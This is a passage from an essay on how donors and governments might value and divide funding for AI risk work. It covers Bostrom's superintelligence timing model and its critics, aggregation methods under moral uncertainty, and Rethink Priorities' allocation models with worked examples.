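It is easy to imagine spending that is more effective than in Jones's baseline. One percent of US GDP is over $310 billion (Gilson 2026), so a full year's GDP is about $31 trillion. Spending that much removes 25 basis points of risk in Jones's baseline, or about 0.0008 basis points per $1 billion. Shulman and Thornley's package removes 0.025 basis points per $1 billion, about 30 times as much. The best projects would presumably reduce risk far more per dollar than the average over $31 trillion, so Jones's model is a poor guide to what the first few billion dollars would achieve.

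Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That claim can hold despite the issue with the units, because present spending is tiny compared with even 1% of GDP. Jones also explains that companies won't fix the problem themselves. Each keeps racing because it believes that the race will continue without it and that it is probably safer than its rivals. Jones suggests taxing the chips used for AI to pay for safety research.

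### Why donors need a stricter test

Even if AI risk work easily passes a government's cost-benefit test, a donor may have better options. A project passes that test if it saves lives for less than about $10 million each, which is some 2,000 times the roughly $5,000 a good global health charity needs to save one. A project that saves lives for $1 million each would easily pass, but the same money could save 200 times as many people through the charity.

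The gap is smaller for what each would pay to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, because the US government counts only Americans, while the donor counts everyone. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the government should pay up to $65 billion to reduce the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). If the catastrophe would kill five billion people, that reduction saves 500,000 lives in expectation. A donor who can save lives through nets for $5,500 each should therefore pay at most $2.75 billion for it, about a twenty-fourth of the government's maximum.

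Shulman and Thornley's package costs $40 billion per basis point of risk removed, so it passes the government's test but fails the donor's. They think it would more likely remove five times as much risk, but even then it would cost $8 billion per basis point and fail the donor's test. AI risk work might be much cheaper per basis point than the rest of the package, but the donor would need separate evidence for that.

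A case for more total spending is also weak evidence about the value of the next dollar, which achieves less once a field's best projects have funding. Shulman and Thornley budget at most $10 billion for AI over the decade, or $1 billion a year. The funders on Manifund's list expect to give about $1.9 billion in 2026, though the true total for AI is lower. So a donor could accept Shulman and Thornley's whole argument and still find that the work it supports already has funding.

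The gap between the two tests may instead be a reason for donors to fund advocacy for the package, even if they should not pay for it directly. Few individuals have an incentive to campaign for a safer world, because the campaigner bears the costs while everyone shares the benefits. If each donated dollar led the government to spend $15 on the package, it would do about as much good as a dollar spent on nets. This calculation leaves out what the government would otherwise have done with the money, and nobody has shown that campaigns achieve such a ratio.

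### When present people also stand to gain

Jones assumes that advanced AI will arrive and asks how much to spend on making it safer, as do Shulman and Thornley. If only present people count, we can also ask when it should arrive. Bostrom (2026) considers this question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, given that AI far more capable than humans might kill people alive today but might also let them live much longer.

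The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch goes well, Bostrom supposes that new medicine will keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

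**(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40**

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

But a patient can also wait for a better surgeon, so in Bostrom's next model the risk falls as safety research advances. Some people die before the launch, however. The model assumes people have 40 years left on average, so each has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before the launch. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a year's delay makes the launch about two percentage points safer. Deaths during that year almost exactly cancel this gain, and the best delay in the model is only eight months. The table shows some of the other results from *Optimal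 Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

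Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. A short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly, and waiting achieves too little if safety barely improves. According to the model, if the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch once it is down to about 19%, however high it was at the start.

That is an extraordinary risk of extinction to accept, and it results partly from the model's assumption that people have a steady 2.5% chance of dying each year. At today's population, that would mean about 205 million deaths a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population, because most people are still far from old age. With that lower rate, the same formula gives about 6% as the risk at which to stop waiting. The true answer is probably somewhere in between, since the people alive today will die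 at a higher rate as they grow older. So the model overstates the harm of short delays.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom adds several refinements, and some of them change the answer a lot. If the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, in the basic model it is best to launch at once. If people discount their own future years by 3% a year, the centuries they might gain matter less, and they should wait 29 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, they should again launch at once. And if each additional year of life is worth a little less than the one before, they should wait 4.4 years. These assumptions are all reasonable, so no single date from the model deserves much trust.

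A later version divides the time before launch into two phases. Until superintelligence is technically possible, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it is possible, they can test the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects safety to improve very quickly for the first few months of this second phase, and then more and more slowly. A delay at the start of the second phase would therefore reduce the risk much more than an equally long delay today. In many scenarios he advises pausing at that point for months or a few years, and in some he also advises speeding up the first phase.

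Testing also makes it unwise to fix a launch date in advance. In Bostrom's model, a system that has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test half the time. The tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is to launch earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This policy helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

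The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live through a long delay, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than young people with comfortable lives. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually shorten the wait. An effective treatment for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would justify a longer wait, because far fewer people would die during it.

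Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It might move development to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously fast when it ended. Bostrom sees fewer of these dangers if the leading developer slows down on its own, because that pause would end when a competitor caught up. But the leading companies are at most months apart, so such a pause could not last long.

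### Would people accept the gamble?

The mathematician Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the model leaves out most of what people want. Haggstrom doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Many people also want humanity to continue after they die.

Bostrom's paper does consider how much people care about each other. Grandparents may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, so these preferences roughly cancel out. But this covers only people who are already alive. In discussions of the paper, Bostrom has replied that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. He has also said that the interests of present people are worth studying separately as one part of a more complete moral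 view.

Even slight concern for later generations changes how long people should wait to launch advanced AI. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people who care only about their own lifespans should wait 9.4 years and launch at a 19% risk. If they would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for the sake of future generations, they could wait almost 20 years, when the risk would be about 6%. Most of the protection a longtermist wants therefore requires only a fairly small sacrifice, provided safety research keeps making progress.

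Other critics point out that the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Almost everyone would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live 1,400 years. Bostrom replies that 97% is only the point at which life expectancy breaks even, not a risk he considers acceptable, and that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance. Both replies are reasonable, but the later models also add up expected years of life, so they treat a 19% risk of extinction like a launch that is certain to kill 19% of people.

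Another problem with the comparison to surgery is that surgeons need their patients' consent. Haggstrom thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A patient with a fatal disease may choose a dangerous operation, but a launch would impose the risk on billions of people, including healthy children. The model also assumes that everyone would receive the new medicine and that nothing worse than death could happen to them. Neither assumption would be safe if a small group controlled the technology.

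Critics have also asked why Bostrom doesn't estimate the chance that ordinary medical research will greatly extend life within a few decades. Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify a longer wait, but includes it only as a separate scenario. Haggstrom worries that the focus on present people gives Bostrom a way to disown a reckless recommendation. The paper does say that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own, but readers can more easily remember a slogan such as "swift to harbor".

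### Safety work or delay

The case for safety research is much less controversial, and the benefits that Bostrom describes make it stronger. If people alive today could live for another 1,400 years, preventing a catastrophe at launch would save 35 times as many years of life as it would if they had only 40 left. (The comparison with nets changes less, because a child saved from malaria might live to benefit too.)

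Faster safety research also reduces the need to wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait in the model is 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is 19%. If better research made the risk fall by 50% a year, the best wait would be only 3.9 years and the risk at launch about 3%. People's average life expectancy would rise from about 910 years to 1,230.

Delay is different because it harms people alive today, while many of its benefits go to people who don't yet exist. Bostrom's 2003 case for accepting ten million years of delay to lower existential risk by one percentage point depended on counting all future lives. In the 2026 model, if the risk is 20%, people should not wait even one year for a one-point reduction. Giving the future little weight can therefore justify a great deal of spending on AI safety, and even a short pause to test a finished system, but it weakens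 the case for a decades-long ban.

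## Dividing a budget among competing moral views

Many donors can't decide how much the future counts, or how much a hen counts. Unlike uncertainty about whether a medicine works, this moral uncertainty can't be resolved by a trial. Donors still have to spend the money, so they need an aggregation method, a rule that turns several moral views into one allocation.

Suppose a donor has $100 million to divide among AI risk work, global health and animal welfare, and finds three views plausible. The table gives the donor's credence in each view and the value of a dollar spent on each cause if that view is right.

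| View | Credence | AI work | Health | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-future | 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-generations | 50% | x | 1 | 0 |
| Animal | 30% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The unknown x is how good AI work is, compared with health, for someone who cares only about the next few generations. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI work put x at about 0.45 if only people now alive count, but x is above 1 in most of Duffy's scenarios. For now, we assume that x is below 1 and that each extra dollar does as much good as the last.

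### Picking a view or adding them up

The simplest method is to follow the most likely theory, which here means giving everything to health. But the answer depends on how the donor counts theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism but divides that credence equally among ten versions of it. Each version gets 9%, so egoism, at 10%, is the most likely theory. If our donor likewise split the near-generations view into two versions, at 25% each, the animal view would become the most likely and the whole $100 million would go to helping animals.

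Choosing the *option* most likely to be right avoids this problem, since both versions would still favor health. But this method ignores how much is at stake. Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favors the pie. She has 30% credence that pigs matter but clams don't, 10% that all animals matter, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. The linguine is most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Yet if only humans matter, Kira loses very little by ordering the curry, and it is the only dish that isn't seriously wrong on any of these views.

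Maximizing expected choiceworthiness takes such differences into account. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favors an option. For each option, the method multiplies each theory's score by the donor's credence in that theory and adds the results, as expected value does with probabilities. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) is a book-length defense of the method. On the scores above, AI work gets 0.2 + 0.5x, health gets 0.5 and animals get 0.3, so all the money goes to AI work if x is above 0.6 and to health if x is below 0.6.

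But scoring every view from 0 to 1 treats the stakes as equal under each, and a longtermist would say they are vastly higher under the far-future view. If we multiply that view's scores by 10,000, AI work gets at least 2,000 and takes the whole budget, whatever x is. (Any multiplier above 2.5 would be enough.) With the multiplier at 10,000, AI work would still win if the donor's credence in the far-future view were only one in 10,000. This is the same problem of fanaticism, except that the budget now depends on an improbable moral theory instead of an improbable event.

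Diminishing returns do little to spread the budget across causes. If each doubling of a cause's budget adds the same amount of value and x is zero, the best shares are proportional to credence multiplied by stakes. AI work then gets 99.96% of the money, and the other two causes share about $40,000.

The donor could instead split the money by credence, giving 20% to AI work, 50% to health and 30% to animals. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant point out in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, though the established theories of moral uncertainty don't support it. The donor doesn't have to compare stakes, and every view gets some money. However, the shares don't change with x until x exceeds 1, when AI work becomes the best choice on two views and its share jumps from 20% to 70%.

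### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed a way for an improbable theory to have some influence without dominating the decision. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what the parliament decides. Bostrom, who was developing the idea with Ord, called it a metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right.

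The delegates can give way on some issues to get what they want on others. In Bostrom's example, someone gives 10% probability to utilitarianism and 90% to egoism. The utilitarian delegates use their few votes where they matter most, so the person donates part of their income to research on existential risk and is otherwise completely selfish.

With ordinary majority voting, the egoists could ignore everybody else. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain, because every vote against it increases the chance of an outcome it dislikes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so nobody has to act on an unlucky draw.

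Newberry and Ord turned this sketch into a more definite proposal twelve years later. In our example, 100 delegates would form groups of 20, 50 and 30. If they had to give everything to one cause, they would have no deal to make and health would win. If they could also propose dividing the money, a 20/50/30 split would give each group exactly what it expected from the lottery. With diminishing returns, every group would prefer the split.

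But the result depends on the voting rule. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a survey of aggregation methods, describes several. Under approval voting, delegates vote for every option they find good enough. If that means a score of at least 0.8, AI work beats health by 70 votes to 50 once x reaches 0.8. Under the Borda rule, which MacAskill has defended for moral uncertainty, a cause gains a point on each view for every cause it beats and loses one for every cause that beats it. Health then wins whether x is 0.01 or 0.99, because only each view's ranking of the causes affects the score. If delegates instead score each option and the highest total wins, the parliament chooses the same option as maximising expected choiceworthiness.

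So holding a parliament doesn't yet settle how much AI work should get. Newberry and Ord also admit that their version can make inconsistent choices. Suppose three equally likely theories rank three options, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord think that avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting this inconsistency, for much the same reason that the dying person offered the devil's tickets has no comfortable way to refuse.

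### Bargaining over the money

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and keep the bargaining. They use a formula from the mathematician John Nash. For each possible allocation, work out how much better it is on each view than some starting point, which represents what happens if the bargain fails. Raise each gain to the power of the donor's credence in that view, multiply the results, and choose the allocation with the largest product. In our example, this means maximising

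**(far-future gain)^0.2 × (near-generations gain)^0.5 × (animal gain)^0.3**

If any view gains nothing, the product is zero, so no view is shut out when all of them can gain. High stakes can't make one view dominate either, because multiplying the far-future scores by 10,000 multiplies every product by 10,000^0.2, or about 6.3, which leaves their order unchanged.

Suppose the starting point is zero on every view, as if the donor spent nothing. Moving a dollar from health to AI work costs only 1 − x on the near-generations view, because AI work has some value there too. At x = 0.4, the cost is 60 cents. The cheaper this move is, the more AI work gets, and its share works out as

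**AI work's share = 0.2 / (1 − x)**

Animals always get 30%. AI work gets 33% at x = 0.4 and 67% at x = 0.7, and health gets the rest. AI work's share reaches its maximum of 70% when x is about 0.71, which leaves nothing for health.

| Method | AI work's share at x = 0 | x = 0.4 | x = 0.7 | x above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest theory | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, far-future stakes × 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
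| Expected choiceworthiness, scores from 0 to 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Split by credence | 20% | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| Nash bargaining from zero | 20% | 33% | 67% | 70% |

The value of x matters in every row except where the far-future view has enormous stakes. In those rows, AI work gets more than a fifth of the money only if it also does fairly well on the near-generations view. A donor who won't let large stakes dominate should therefore worry less about how many people could live in the galaxy and more about how many lives AI work is likely to save this century.

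### Can we compare stakes across theories?

The 10,000 in the table depends on a common unit of value, and it is unclear what that unit could be. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) showed in 2018 how much depends on the choice of unit. Suppose you have 50% credence that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human and 50% that it doesn't matter at all. If you measure value in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, which is enough for campaigns that help hundreds of hens per dollar to beat most human charities.

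Measuring value in chicken lives reverses the recommendation, even though the credences are the same. A human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, say a billion. The average is about 500 million, so chickens hardly count. Open Philanthropy found the first calculation more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for preferring it.

The same problem affects the far-future view. If we measure stakes in happy lives, no matter who lives them, far more is at stake on that view than on any other. But someone with a person-affecting view rejects that measure, and might think that our duty to a child with malaria matters more than anything we could do for the far future. A longtermist can reasonably reply that 10^16 lives is more than 8 billion on any sensible scale. That reply is persuasive when both theories add up welfare, but less so when the dispute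 is about whether welfare can be added up at all.

Scoring every view from 0 to 1 avoids the comparison, but the result then depends on which options are available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is unsure whether animals matter. The table shows the value of four proposals under two utilitarian views.

| Proposal | All species count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
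| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that harms people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah finds the views equally likely. Without the rat experiment, rescaling each column to run from 0 to 1 gives the disease project an average of 0.7 and the cash 0.5. Adding the experiment makes the other three proposals look almost equally good on the all-species view, because they are all so much better than it. The cash now averages 0.93 and the disease project 0.91, so including a proposal that nobody would fund has changed the winner.

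A fairly good remedy is to set the scale using only options that no other option matches or beats on every view. This excludes the rat experiment. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord instead propose equalising how widely each theory's scores vary, rather than the distance from worst to best. In our three-view example, this would raise the value of x at which AI work wins from 0.6 to about 0.65. The choice between reasonable scales therefore matters much less here than the decision to put the views on an equal footing.

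### Does a view with more at stake deserve more say?

Most people feel that a choice should sometimes depend on how much is at stake under each moral theory. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves considers someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is fine and slightly better than not eating it, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is seriously wrong. If they maximized expected choiceworthiness, they would probably abstain. If they used Nash bargaining, starting from a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals their credence in it, they would eat meat with 90% probability. With only two options, the Nash formula gives the same result even if much more is at stake under one theory than the other.

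Nash bargaining, which treats moral theories as parties negotiating a compromise, can give each theory what matters most to it when several decisions are made together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to local homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She is equally confident in two theories. On a utilitarian theory, killing the one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. On a common-sense theory, killing is much worse and helping the homeless is slightly better. If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, she should flip a coin for each. If she bargains over both together, the compromise can be to let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which is nearly the best outcome on both theories.

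This is an attractive way to give the far-future view more than 20% of the money. Its delegates could concede decisions about the donor's diet, career and promises to friends in return for a larger share of the budget. But nobody can consider every decision of a lifetime at once, and the AI share would depend on which decisions the donor chose to include. Expected choiceworthiness doesn't have this problem if the decisions are independent and the scales stay fixed.

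A donor might try to get the same effect by giving a theory more weight in contexts where it seems more relevant. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a broad class of such methods can choose an option that is worse than an alternative on every theory. For example, suppose health beats AI work by 6 to 5 on one theory and by 2 to 1 on another. A donor who judges AI work mostly by the first theory and health mostly by the second will choose AI work, even though health scores higher on both.

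### Where the bargain starts

In a wage dispute, the starting point is whatever happens if talks break down. There are no actual talks between moral theories, so the donor has to choose the starting point. The table shows the Nash bargaining result in our example at x = 0.4.

| Starting point | AI work | Health | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on every view | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| Each view directs its own share of the budget | 20% | 50% | 30% |
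| Everything goes to health | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| −1 on the near-generations view, zero on the others | 48% | 0% | 52% |

When each view's delegates already direct their own share, the near-generations delegates benefit from the 20% that goes to AI work without giving anything up. They therefore have no reason to accept less for health, and the allocation stays at 20/50/30 for any x below 1. If bargaining starts from zero instead, they must in effect accept less health funding in return for that benefit. The value of the whole budget on their view falls from 0.58 to 0.5, so they would be better off leaving the talks and spending their half.

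The last row shows that the method can give strange results. If failing to agree would be a disaster on the near-generations view, its delegates will accept almost anything, so that view gets nothing for its favorite cause even though it is the most likely of the three. The formula also gives almost no guidance if the donor has any credence in a theory on which every outcome is equally good, because that theory never gains anything and the product is therefore always zero.

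Rethink Priorities prefers to start with each view spending its own share, which makes sense for a foundation whose departments have separate budgets. Bargaining then changes the split only if there are deals to make. Suppose x is zero and a pandemic project scores 0.7 on both the far-future and near-generations views. If each view's delegates move a dollar to it, both views gain 1.4 instead of 1. As a rule of thumb, Rethink Priorities expects such compromises only on projects at least half as good as each side's favorite. Without the pandemic project, our example has no such compromise, because health is worth nothing on the far-future view.

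Delegates might also make bets with each other. For example, those who expect advanced AI soon could take more money now and promise to repay it to global health if the technology doesn't arrive. Rethink Priorities suspects such bets would be among the most common deals, but circumstances may change before repayment is due.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a different worry, which is that when returns are constant, Nash bargaining treats dividing the $100 million as no better than a lottery that gives all of it to one cause, with odds equal to the shares. People who like to split their donations would probably be less happy with the lottery. Perhaps they split because of diminishing returns, which expected choiceworthiness can already handle. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the best version of expected choiceworthiness was superior, but the published version,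 *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, calls this an open question.

### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Coefficient Giving, which directed over $1 billion in 2025, uses a looser method called worldview diversification. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews, which centre on global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. Each combines moral assumptions with beliefs about what counts as good evidence and how change happens. The organisation funds each worldview according to how credible it seems overall, without putting the four on a common scale. This resembles a split by credence, but Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula.

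Diminishing returns are a reason to diversify even if we can compare the worldviews. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky guessed that in some causes ten times as much money would do only twice as much good. Suppose a given sum does five units of good in the best of ten worldviews and one unit in each of the others. Spending that sum on each of the ten does 14 units of good, while spending the whole amount on the best does only ten. But if the best were more than nine times as good as each of the others, putting everything into it would beat an even split. Karnofsky accepts that diminishing returns can't justify diversifying when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude, and many longtermists believe that one is.

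Karnofsky's other main argument doesn't need a common scale. It uses a thought experiment in which people with different values must agree on how to use their money before they know who will be rich. They might all promise that whoever becomes rich will support everyone's most important causes until returns start to fall. On Karnofsky's figures, the rich person would lose at most about half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and each of the others would gain far more.

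The method also allows for exceptional opportunities. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a funder for whom cage-free campaigns do 2,500 times as much good per dollar as the best ordinary health charities. The funder then finds a treatment for a rare disease that is 1,000 times as good as those charities. A strictly maximising funder would still give every dollar to the cage-free campaigns, but Open Philanthropy sees a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment.

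In 2018, it expected to give at least half its money to work aimed at the long term and about a tenth to straightforward charity, such as GiveWell's recommendations. It also noted that the near-term benefits to people might be enough to justify some work on catastrophic risks. In our example, x would then be above 1, and such work could draw on two budgets instead of one.

These shares can change for reasons unrelated to credence. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expects much more philanthropic money for global health in the coming years and wants charities to be ready for it.

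Coefficient Giving thinks smaller donors may do better to focus on one area. That is good advice if the reason to diversify is diminishing returns, since a $10,000 gift won't exhaust the best opportunities in any cause. But if the reason is that nobody can compare the worldviews, small donors have as much reason to diversify as large ones.

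## Using published models to allocate money

To divide a budget, a donor has to combine guesses about extinction risk, the size of the future, the value of a hen's welfare and the right aggregation method, which few people can do in their heads. Rethink Priorities has built two public models that do the arithmetic. The first is a teaching tool with imaginary charities, and Rethink Priorities uses the second to divide real donations.

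### The Moral Parliament Tool

The Moral Parliament Tool, released in 2024, lets users fill an imaginary parliament with delegates from different worldviews. Each worldview is a set of scores from 0 to 1 that cover which creatures count, whether they must already exist to count, whether creating good matters as much as preventing harm, what makes an outcome good, and how much risk is acceptable. The Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to animals, values justice but not pleasure, and is strongly averse to risk.

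Each of the 19 imaginary projects has a matching profile that gives the share of the benefits going to each kind of creature, the chances that the project fails or backfires, and its *scale*, which is how much good it would do if it succeeded and someone valued all its effects. The tool combines each project's profile with each worldview's profile to score the project on that worldview. The user then picks an aggregation method to turn the scores into a budget.

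One of the projects, the Cassandra Fund, warns the public about existential threats so that governments will pass safety laws. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project. Even so, it gets little money when every worldview has equal representation, whether the delegates use expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining or approval voting. When Rethink Priorities made the scale ten times larger, the project did well under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining. It still did badly under approval voting, which rewards projects with support from many worldviews. Estimates of how many people the future could hold differ by far more than a factor of ten.

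Rethink Priorities chose the default scales to make the projects rank in an intuitive order under the worldviews, so the scales are not independent evidence. With a large enough scale, even a project called Artists Without Borders ranks first under almost every worldview. The tool is therefore good for learning how the methods behave, but it can't show whether existential risk work is better or worse than the alternatives.

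Rethink Priorities also built a parliament to resemble the effective altruism community, based on a 2019 survey in which about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism. Two-thirds of the delegates are utilitarians of some kind, and a quarter of those care only about reducing suffering. The delegates chose among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

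| Method | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest worldview | Catastrophic risks |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare alone |
| Approval voting | Some for each area, but little for standard health projects |
| Each worldview spends its share, with or without Nash bargaining | The widest spread |

The delegates and their beliefs are the same in every row. Diminishing returns explain some of the spreading, but the general pattern was the same without them. The organisation's essay *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* cites this disagreement between methods as one of its main reasons to doubt that any single cause is clearly best.

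### From fund estimates to a budget

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among eight existing funds. Two work on global health and three on animal welfare. The other three are Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, and Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity. The model behind the fund works in four steps.

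1. Researchers estimate what an extra dollar achieves in each fund, in that field's own units. Health funds save years of life, prevent disability and raise incomes. Animal funds prevent years of suffering, and catastrophe funds save expected years of human life.
2. Each worldview turns these estimates into a single score per fund, using its own moral weights, discounts for later effects and attitude to risk.
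3. Each aggregation method distributes an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million. After every step, the funds that received money become less attractive because of diminishing returns.
4. The final allocation is an average of the methods' allocations, weighted by Rethink Priorities' credence in each method.

At launch, the model had 14 worldviews and nine aggregation methods. Commenters on the announcement put the animal welfare share at 46%, or $92 million of the assumed budget, including 13% for the EA Animal Welfare Fund. That leaves 54% for global health, AI, biosecurity and nuclear policy. The split among the last three is especially uncertain. Rethink Priorities warns in its *Methodology* that small changes in the shares of extinction risk from AI, biology and nuclear weapons can move a significant part of the money.

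Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* gives three reasons not to spend all the money on AI, despite how much is at stake: many AI projects are speculative, other charities help people now, and even slight risk aversion or cluelessness favors a mixed portfolio. Only the third is an adequate reason, because an expected value already accounts for a low chance of success, and help for people today can't outweigh an astronomically large future on a worldview that counts present and future people equally.

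### A worked case

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* works through several examples using data from 31 March 2026. Donor Compass is a public version of the model that runs on the user's own assumptions. In the first example, a donor has $10 million, gives animals no weight, and maximises expected value. They count effects in the first five years in full and later effects progressively less, down to a tenth of full weight beyond 500 years.

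For GiveWell's fund, the life-years saved in the first four periods are 11,706, 910, 325 and 65. There are none after the first century. Multiplying each figure by the donor's weight for that period gives

**(11,706 × 1) + (910 × 0.95) + (325 × 0.85) + (65 × 0.7) = 12,892**

Benefits to health and income bring GiveWell's total to about 20,000. The biosecurity fund saves around 10^32 expected life-years beyond the year 500. Even if those life-years count for only a tenth of their value, the fund scores about 10^31, so it gets the whole $10 million.

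The second donor has the same moral weights but distrusts the most optimistic simulations. Outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile count in full. Above that, their weight falls to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th. The table shows both donors' scores.

| Fund | Maximises expected value | Distrusts the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Nuclear policy | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
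| AI | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead exposure | 18,689 | 16,994 |

All three catastrophe funds now have negative scores, and GiveWell gets all the money. Rethink Priorities says this is because the model now treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful, but a project can get a negative score even when its most likely outcome is no effect. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of preventing extinction, a 1% chance of causing it, and otherwise does nothing. The rule counts the 2% as about 0.07% and leaves the 1% almost unchanged, so a project that is twice as likely to help as to harm gets a negative score. A donor who distrusts optimistic estimates may have equally good reason to distrust the most pessimistic ones.

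The AI fund does surprisingly badly in both columns. Ord thinks AI is a greater existential risk than engineered pandemics or nuclear war, but here the AI fund has only a tenth of the biosecurity fund's expected value. In the second column, removing most of the best 2.5% of outcomes takes the score from slightly positive to extremely negative, which suggests that the model is subtracting enormous possible harms from slightly larger possible benefits. On these figures, if the benefits were about 4% smaller and the harms stayed the same, the AI fund would have no positive value even for a donor who simply maximises expected value.

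Nobody can estimate the benefits or the harms to within 4%. Critics of AI safety research worry that it speeds up AI development, so the model should include some chance of harm. But the AI fund's score depends far more on that chance than on the number of future people, which multiplies both the benefits and the harms.

The next table shows the other worked examples, with AI in its own column. For the mixed donors, the percentages are their credence in each view.

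| Donor and budget | AI | Biosecurity and nuclear | Global health | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected value, $100 million | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% expected value, 80% distrustful, $10 million, split by credence | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| The same donor, expected choiceworthiness | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% expected value, 30% distrustful, $100 million, split by credence | 0% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
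| 45% expected value, 40% animal welfare, 15% health-focused, $100 million, split by credence | 0% | 45% | 15% | 40% |

AI gets nothing in any of them. Under expected choiceworthiness, biosecurity scores above zero if the donor has more than about 4% credence in maximising expected value, but the AI fund does so only if that credence is above about 96%. Donors who care about the far future therefore can't assume that a model which counts it will allocate money to AI.

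### How much weight the far future gets

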